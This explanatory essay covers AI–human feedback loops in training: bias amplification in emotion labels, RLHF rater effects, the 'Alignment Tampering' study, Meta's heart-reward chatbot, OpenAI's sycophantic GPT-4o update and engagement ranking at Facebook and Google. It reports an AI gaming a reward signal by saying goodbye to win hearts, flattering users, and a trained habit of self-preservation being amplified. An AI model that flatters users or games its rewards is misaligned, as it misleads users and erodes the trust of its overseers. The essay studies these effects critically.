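In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a small error about emotion from people to a neural network and then to other people. In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so each array had a right answer, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. More than half of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, after which people mostly corrected themselves.

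The researchers trained a network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them more sad. Then 50 new people did the task, first alone and then for 300 trials with the network. On each of those trials they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The table includes only the answers they gave before seeing the network's.

| Who judged | Share of "more sad" answers |
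|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people working alone | 49.9% |
| New people, first 50 trials with the network | 50.7% |
| New people, last 50 trials with the network | 61.4% |

In a comparison chain, people replaced the network. They studied 100 arrays with the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays. They called 54.8% of the new arrays more sad, which was not reliably different from the first group's share. Another 50 people then saw this second group's answers. Their share of "more sad" judgments went from 50.6% to 51.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it did not rise over time.

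### Why the network had more influence

The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, its bias was only 1 percentage point. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias without amplifying it. But when they used random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every array as sad. If labels have nothing to do with the faces, always answering "sad" matches 53% of them, and no other rule does better. People's labels, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these extremes, and the network turned their 3-point bias into a 15-point bias.

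The researchers then tested whether people learned more from the network because of its answers or because they knew it was an AI. They told some people that the network's answers came from a person, and told others that people's answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
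| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Whether people changed their answers immediately depended most on whether they were told the other answers came from a person or an AI. Both this description and the answers themselves affected how much bias people learned over time. The network's answers leaned further towards sadness than people's did, and people gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI.

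A second experiment shows that this influence can also make people more accurate. People estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and committed to an answer before seeing an algorithm's. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at baseline. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both algorithms had influenced them about equally.

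The researchers also used the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced a White man 85% of the time when prompted to show a financial manager. After viewing these images, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such rise.

### Emotion labels as training data

Systems that read emotion from faces learn from labels much like those in the first experiment. If a developer used this network to score users' faces, it would label ambiguous faces as sad far too often. An assistant trained to reduce that score might learn to comfort people who were fine. Checking how often raters say "sad" would not reveal the problem, because 53% is only slightly more than half. The developer would have to test the trained network on faces whose correct labels are known, and real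 users' faces have no such labels.

The experiment is weaker evidence about systems that learn to change people. The researchers trained the network only to match labels, so it had no incentive to influence people, and the change it caused in the new participants was a side effect.

The researchers also did not retrain the network on the last 50 trials. If they had, it would have started from a bias of 11 points instead of 3. The earlier arithmetic of self-reinforcing error suggests the bias could then have kept growing, but that is an extrapolation. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the learned bias lasts. Participants judged strangers' photographs rather than reporting their own feelings, so the result is evidence about how people label emotion, but little evidence about whether they would come to feel sadder.

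### Praise that depends on the learner

People who train a machine often react to its progress as well as to its latest action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal while avoiding certain squares. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

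The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. For two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The ratings of its first step in that round differed:

| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
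| Good | −10.8 |

Workers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, possibly because they get tired, but tiredness can't easily explain why the same step drew praise in one group and punishment in the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the *advantage* of an action:

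A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected total from the learner's usual behaviour. The formula has the same form as the baseline model of feeling, with the learner's habits as the baseline. Once the learner always takes the good action, Q equals V and the praise drops to zero. The formula doesn't fit the middle row of the table, where a dog that was alright and stayed alright had an advantage of about zero but got the harshest average rating. Perhaps workers were punishing it for failing to improve.

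A robot can unlearn a behavior when the praise for it weakens. The researchers compared their own algorithm with TAMER, an older one that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action. With TAMER, they used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until it fell below the estimate for moving. The researchers' algorithm doesn't have this problem because it makes an action more likely whenever it is praised. The experiment shows that unlearning can happen but not how often, because the researchers designed the scenario to expose the flaw and one of them was the trainer.

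Praise doesn't always fade. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes earlier tests of TAMER in which positive feedback increased as the robot improved. In one, 17% of people kept praising a program that played Tetris terribly. These results are compatible with the dog experiment, because total praise can rise as more actions deserve it, even while praise for any one action falls.

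Later work has tested the algorithm more than the psychology. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, cites MacGlashan and colleagues as its source for the fading and reports that a similar algorithm also worked when learning directly from images.

Related experiments have since tested whether people behave differently when they know they are training an AI. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had people split small sums of money in a bargaining game, with roughly 200 to 300 participants in each of five experiments. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), those who thought they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them the training was over, so giving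 feedback had apparently changed them. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers found that people still rejected unfair offers when accepting them would have trained the AI to earn more in later rounds. Neither project varied how well the AI was doing, so neither repeats the dog experiment.

The dog experiment suggests another reason a chat assistant might get fewer hearts over time. Users who heart a reply to encourage the assistant may stop once it reliably does what they wanted, even if they enjoy the replies as much as ever. A reward model that counts the missing hearts as lost appeal would then push the assistant away from replies they like.

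### Changing the question

Training on people's comparisons, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires an assumption about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's choices to fit the assumption, instead of the reverse.

Participants learned the scoring rules of a driving game and then compared pairs of short paths. For example, a van might collect coins while driving away from its destination in one path, and head straight there but not yet arrive in the other. The first path may have the higher score so far, but the second reflects better decisions. Most algorithms assume that people choose by the score so far, while an alternative assumes that they choose by the quality of the decisions.

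The table gives the share of choices that fitted each assumption, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers had tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure beside each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training people in the rule | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
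| Training them, then switching to a new game | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

The rewording that worked replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a further experiment using a game with random jumps, new wordings did not reliably move choices towards the intended rule.

Most groups had about ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. The significance tests treat every choice as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the smaller differences are less certain than they look. The researchers also asked the training groups a different question. People trained on the score so far had to say which path had the highest score so far, which is closer to doing arithmetic than to stating a preference. When later asked how often they agreed that this path was better,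 they gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for people trained on the quality of decisions.

People can therefore supply data that fits the assumption about how they choose by following a rule they only half accept. Data that fitted the assumption better usually led to better learned rewards in this study. However, training people to choose by the score accumulated so far made the learned rewards worse, even though their choices fitted the assumption far better.

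Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check the results because they had taught participants the true scores, but nobody has true scores for how a kind reply feels. If a developer changed a rating question from "Did you like this?" to "Did this help?", ratings might jump overnight even though users' feelings had not changed. Anyone comparing ratings from before and after could mistake the jump for drift.

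### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Some shifts in feedback could come from raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that paid raters who spend long periods on distressing material may start to favour replies that comfort immediately and delay advice. They call this *rater state shift*. The hypothesis is untested, and the paper contains no data on raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related but different work.

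The arithmetic shows why a shared shift would matter. If 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall share moves by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. More raters would not remove this, since a shared bias doesn't average out. For two replies that would otherwise be tied, the reward model now sees 53% against 47% and gives the comforting one an advantage of log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of that reply by

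exp(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. With λ = 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional comfort.
- Affected models show this style mostly in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all in factual ones.
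- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing topics.
- Affected models comfort more and redirect people to advice or resources less.
- When a message falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The others are about finished models, which could show much the same pattern if a company had deliberately made its assistant comforting. The planned pilot study would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed measures of style work, but it could not show whether raters' distress caused any difference between the stages.

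The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Raters who read comforting replies all day might get used to them and start to prefer brisker ones, which would still bias the data, but in the opposite direction.

### A bias that arrives with the better answer

A model can distort its own training data without affecting the raters. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with a harmless bias toward mentioning "AI". They trained a small language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its replies were good and mentioned AI, while the rest were poor and didn't. Then they put the model through standard preference training, with GPT-4.1 standing in for human raters. GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and they paired the best reply with the worst.

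In 41.2% of the pairs GPT-4.1 judged, only the preferred reply mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected reply did. Human raters gave similar results, 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two replies were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The comparisons recorded which reply was better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word too. After training, the share of replies that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%.

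The researchers tried several variations:

- They replaced the habit with nine others, including promoting Nike, praising military strength and trying to preserve itself. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies amplified all nine.
- When the biased replies were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 still raised the share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise.
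- They used the biased comparisons to train two other models that had no such link between quality and the word. Mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.
- They scored replies with four independent reward models that disliked the word. The bias still grew, because picking the better replies also picked the ones that mentioned AI.

Fixing the reward model is therefore not enough. Repeatedly collecting fresh feedback slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, because by then both replies in most new pairs mentioned AI and the comparison no longer favoured the word. But the quality of replies also improved more slowly. Two of three specialised reward models had a similar trade-off, and with the third, the bias reached 100%.

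The mechanism does not require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests it. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. That seems plausible for style. If an assistant's most careful replies also happened to be its warmest, users who wanted careful answers would also train it to be warm.

The hypothetical developer who leaves the closing line off one reply in fifty can avoid crediting the line for the quality of the rest of the reply by choosing those replies at random. This works for a sentence that software can remove, but much less well for a tone that runs through the whole answer.

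### Finding out which loop is running

The raters' tastes stayed the same in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, while the people in Glickman and Sharot's changed. To tell these cases apart, a developer could make pairs of replies that differ only in the suspect feature, such as the closing line, and show them to both regular users and people who have never used the assistant.

If regular users and newcomers are both indifferent to the line but the reward model scores it highly, the error is in the data. If regular users want the line and newcomers don't, the assistant may have changed what its users want, or people who liked the line may have stayed longer. Randomly assigning newcomers to versions with and without the line would distinguish these explanations. Both loops can run at once. For example, a line may first spread because it accompanies good answers, and users may then come to miss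 it.

The two errors also need different repairs. A developer can discard misleading comparisons, collect matched pairs and train again. If the assistant has already changed people, deleting data does not reverse that change, and their next reactions would bring the same error into the new dataset. The developer would have to change what those people see and wait, or temporarily rely on the judgments of people the assistant has not yet affected.

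## What deployed systems have shown

Companies that train on user reactions can test a change on millions of people, but they rarely publish much of what they learn. The most useful accounts come from Meta's chatbot team, OpenAI, leaked Facebook documents and Google. Only Google's experiments isolate how a product changed its users, and they measured ad clicks rather than feelings.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

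Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people would return. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who were keen from the start may both tap hearts and come back.

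To build the reward model, the researchers labelled a million replies from real conversations by whether the user had hearted them. Hearts are rare, so the researchers oversampled hearted replies to make up 10% of the data. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the label from the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so none of them had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

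The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In the live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
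| Hearts compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. That interval is probably too narrow because its calculation assumes that every prompt is independent, even though one person can send many.

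Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons and has no natural zero, so the differences in score are more informative. By the standard formula for such models, a gap of 0.25 points means that raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The aggressive version was therefore somewhat less helpful, although users gave it more hearts.

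The model's frequent farewells came from a habit of its users, who often heart the last reply as a way of closing a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The data didn't record that the user was already leaving, so the reward model learned that farewells get hearts, and the policy began saying goodbye to people who wanted to go on talking. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. As with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, training rewarded something that had only accompanied what people liked.

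But the farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about two more replies per hundred than the baseline. Even if each of those replies had received hearts at twice the average rate, total hearts would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain probably came from the model's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

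The paper doesn't report how heart reactions changed over time, so it can't show whether users got used to the new tone. If Meta's 28% gain shrank in the same proportion as the appeal of warm models did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, it would fall to about 10%, but ratings and heart reactions may not fade at the same rate.

Meta dealt with the goodbyes by keeping the weight on heart reactions low. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding heart reactions only for replies that score well on helpfulness. That should prevent most misplaced goodbyes, but the appeal of a cheerful tone can fade even when every reply is helpful.

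### An update that users liked at first

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o over two days, finishing on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

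OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Meta's weights illustrate how an added signal can do this. With helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, helpfulness has 70% of the total weight. Adding 0.3 for hearts reduces its share to 54%, even though its own weight is unchanged. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives its weights or describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

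Several checks could have stopped the release:

- Automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

OpenAI sided with the users over the experts and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn good ratings should do well whether people are rewarding good answers or flattery. The experts' unease was more independent evidence, although nobody could quantify it. Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour in simulations, and later experiments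 found that many people prefer sycophantic AI after brief use.

The update was in use for only a few days, so it is poor evidence about hedonic adaptation or lasting changes in users. Drift is one possible reason that feedback from the full release helped expose a problem the small test had missed. People may have come to dislike the flattery after a day or two, but a much larger audience would also contain more people who disliked it from the start. OpenAI's statements don't distinguish these explanations.

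In its first statement, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. Three days later, in a second statement, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

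Most of these changes should help catch flattery visible on the first day. Only the emphasis on long-term satisfaction deals with reactions that change, and OpenAI did not define "long-term satisfaction". If it means that people still approve of the assistant months later, it also lengthens the time horizon. As Bob's case showed, a system can score well on such a measure by changing what people approve of.

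### Five points for an angry face

Facebook was rewarding emotional reactions years before chatbots did. In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, and the company decided to rank its News Feed by what it called "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents, many of which the former product manager Frances Haugen gave to the US authorities, show how it scored them. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN, gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

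| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A holiday photo with 100 likes from friends, which count in full, would score 100. A news story with 20 angry faces and 10 long comments would score 400 if they all came from friends and 120 if they all came from strangers, more than the photo in both cases.

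An "angry" reaction earned as many points as a "love" reaction. Before the launch, one employee asked colleagues whether weighting reactions so heavily would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Reactions can also mean different things in different places. In 2019, another employee noted that people in Myanmar found a "haha" reaction insulting on a post that wasn't meant to be funny.

Facebook had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. A reaction's value therefore depended partly on how much it would change the recipient's behaviour. Staff came close to writing an influence incentive into the score by hand, although their purpose was to get friends posting again.

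*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an investigation for *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

The benefit to the company did not last either. According to an internal note described by Metz, by early 2019 the ranking team no longer considered the metric an effective way to increase visits. Users might have tired of the posts it favoured, but Facebook was changing much else in the feed at the same time.

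### Publishers and parties change what they post

The chatbot examples involve only a system and its users. Facebook's ranking also affected the people who wrote the posts, who could adapt to the ranking weights much faster than readers' tastes could change.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Hagey and Horwitz report that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost some of it that year.

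Facebook's own data supported part of his complaint. A researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers. The resulting memo, which Metz quotes, predicted that some publishers would put profit before their audience's wellbeing.

Political parties reported a similar pressure. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works."

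These estimates come from people with a reason to blame the algorithm for their own choices. The change also reached all publishers and parties at about the same time, so no comparable group kept the old ranking. There is good evidence that publishers and parties believed angry posts did better, and decent evidence that they acted on this belief. It is unclear how much of the rise in negativity Facebook caused.

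Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone made roughly this point when he replied to Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested three strengths of the scale before launch and kept revising it in response to research and feedback.

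Facebook eventually cut the weight on angry reactions, first to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, to zero. Internal research had found that angry and "haha" reactions were especially common on misinformation and toxic posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin also list an internal test that used predicted anger to reduce the effect of angry reactions on ranking, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Public relations played some part in the decision, since staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

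If the points for anger had made publishers more negative, removing them should have made publishers less negative, at least after a few months. None of these reports includes a comparison of publishers' posts before and after the change. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, because the change came about a month before a US presidential election and angry posts could still earn many points from long comments.

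### Whether likes teach people to post outrage

Professional publishers study their numbers and have money at stake. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary users also learn from reactions. They trained software to recognise moral outrage in tweets, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people.

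When the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled on one day, that person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had, and their outrage and feedback over the previous week. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers liked.

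People expressed more outrage the day after feedback exceeded the previous week's average, which suggests that surprise mattered and fits the idea of a reward prediction error. Below-average feedback reduced outrage in only one of the two samples, perhaps because missing likes are harder to notice than extra ones.

Brady and colleagues argue that an effect of 2% to 3% could add up over time and across a network. It could, but if people respond to surprise, a single lasting rise in likes would stop encouraging outrage once they came to expect it. Outrage would then keep growing only if the rewards kept growing or new users kept arriving and learning that outrage earns likes.

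The tweets alone can't establish that likes cause outrage, because a growing scandal might raise both. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter. Each participant chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and saw after each choice how many likes the tweet got. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for some participants, who learned to choose those instead.

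People evidently learn to post whatever gets rewarded, whether or not it expresses outrage. But the researchers gave participants an incentive to get likes, so the experiments don't show how strongly likes influence people who have other reasons to post. Most platforms also display only approval. In the simulations in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023), people generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could see counts of positive reactions but not negative ones.

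None of this measures what people felt. Brady and colleagues suggest that people may tire of being outraged but keep posting outrage because it still earns likes. A log of posts would then not show that the emotion had faded. Readers are no better at detecting this, since *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that they tend to see more outrage in others than is there. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* did ask people about their feelings. They reported 0.19 standard deviations more anger and disgust when they had used Twitter, though people who are already angry may also be more likely to open it.

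### How Google measured learned blindness to ads

If a search engine shows too many bad ads, people learn to ignore the good ones too. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness", and they call the opposite change, in which people become more willing to click, "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured both.

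An ordinary randomised test can't isolate the effect of what users have learned. If one group sees more ads for three months, its clicks differ from the other group's both because its pages look different today and because its users have learned something from the pages they saw before. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the product, often by more than the size of the learned effect. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for this with statistics, so they changed the experiment.

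Their first method has three steps:

1. Randomly divide browsers into two groups, show both the normal pages, and check that they behave alike.
2. Show one group the new version for weeks or months, while the other group keeps the normal one.
3. Return both groups to the normal version and compare their clicks.

In the third step, everyone sees the same kind of page at the same time, so any difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw earlier.

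This gives an answer only when the test is over. To track the learning during the test, Google also picks a new random set of browsers each day from a large pool that nearly always sees the normal version, and gives them the new version for that day only. It then compares them with the long-term group. Again, both groups see the same page that day and differ only in what they saw before.

The same design would work for the imaginary assistant's closing line. If its users behaved as in the original example and nothing else had changed, the developer would find these numbers of hearts per 10,000 replies in week six:

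| What users saw in weeks one to five | Reply with the warm line today | Plain reply today |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 30 | 10 |
| Mostly the warm line | 10 | 3 |

The difference within each row is the immediate effect of the line on people with the same history. The difference within each column is the induced drift, a loss of 20 hearts on warm replies and 7 on plain ones. The developer in the original example had only the second row and a memory of week one, so a redesigned heart button or a stressful month could have explained the drop. When both rows come from the same week, those changes would affect everyone equally.

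Google followed ten changes to its ads in this way. After each change, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled. The rate was roughly the same for all ten, and the curves were close to exponential, as in the simple baseline model. A developer can use such a curve to forecast the total effect of a change. If clicks have fallen by 3% after one month and 4.5% after two, the monthly loss is halving, and the total should approach 6%.

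*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the change depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including how useful the advertiser's own page was. Better ads made people more willing to click. Habituation doesn't explain this, because repetition alone should have made them less willing. Users were apparently learning how useful Google ads were.

In response to these results, Google adjusted its ad auction in 2011 to account for how showing an ad would affect users' later behaviour. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited. A myopic measure would have favoured more ads. But counting later clicks also gave Google an influence incentive. The known way to change people in this case was to show them better ads, which is fairly harmless,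 but the measure does not rule out harmful ways of changing them.

Google identified people by browser cookies, which users can delete, so the people left in the long-term groups may have been unusual. The researchers point out that this bias would be unlikely to track ad quality as closely as the results did. Services with accounts, such as LinkedIn, can avoid much of this problem. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on how members' behaviour changed over time with different ads.

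Google's method has two other limits that matter more for systems that learn from feelings. Randomly dividing users shows how users change, but Hohnhold and colleagues note that it can't show how advertisers or publishers respond, so it would have missed BuzzFeed's response to Facebook's weights. The method also measures only clicks or hearts, so to track feelings a developer would need to ask some users in each group how they feel.

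If a chat assistant remembers earlier conversations, the developer would also have to keep those memories out of the comparison, because a user who returns to the plain version may still get replies shaped by chats with the warm one. The developer would need to stop retraining during the test or train a separate model for each group. Otherwise, hearts given by people who had grown used to warmth would help train the model that the comparison group was using, and the two groups would become more alike for reasons unrelated to adaptation.
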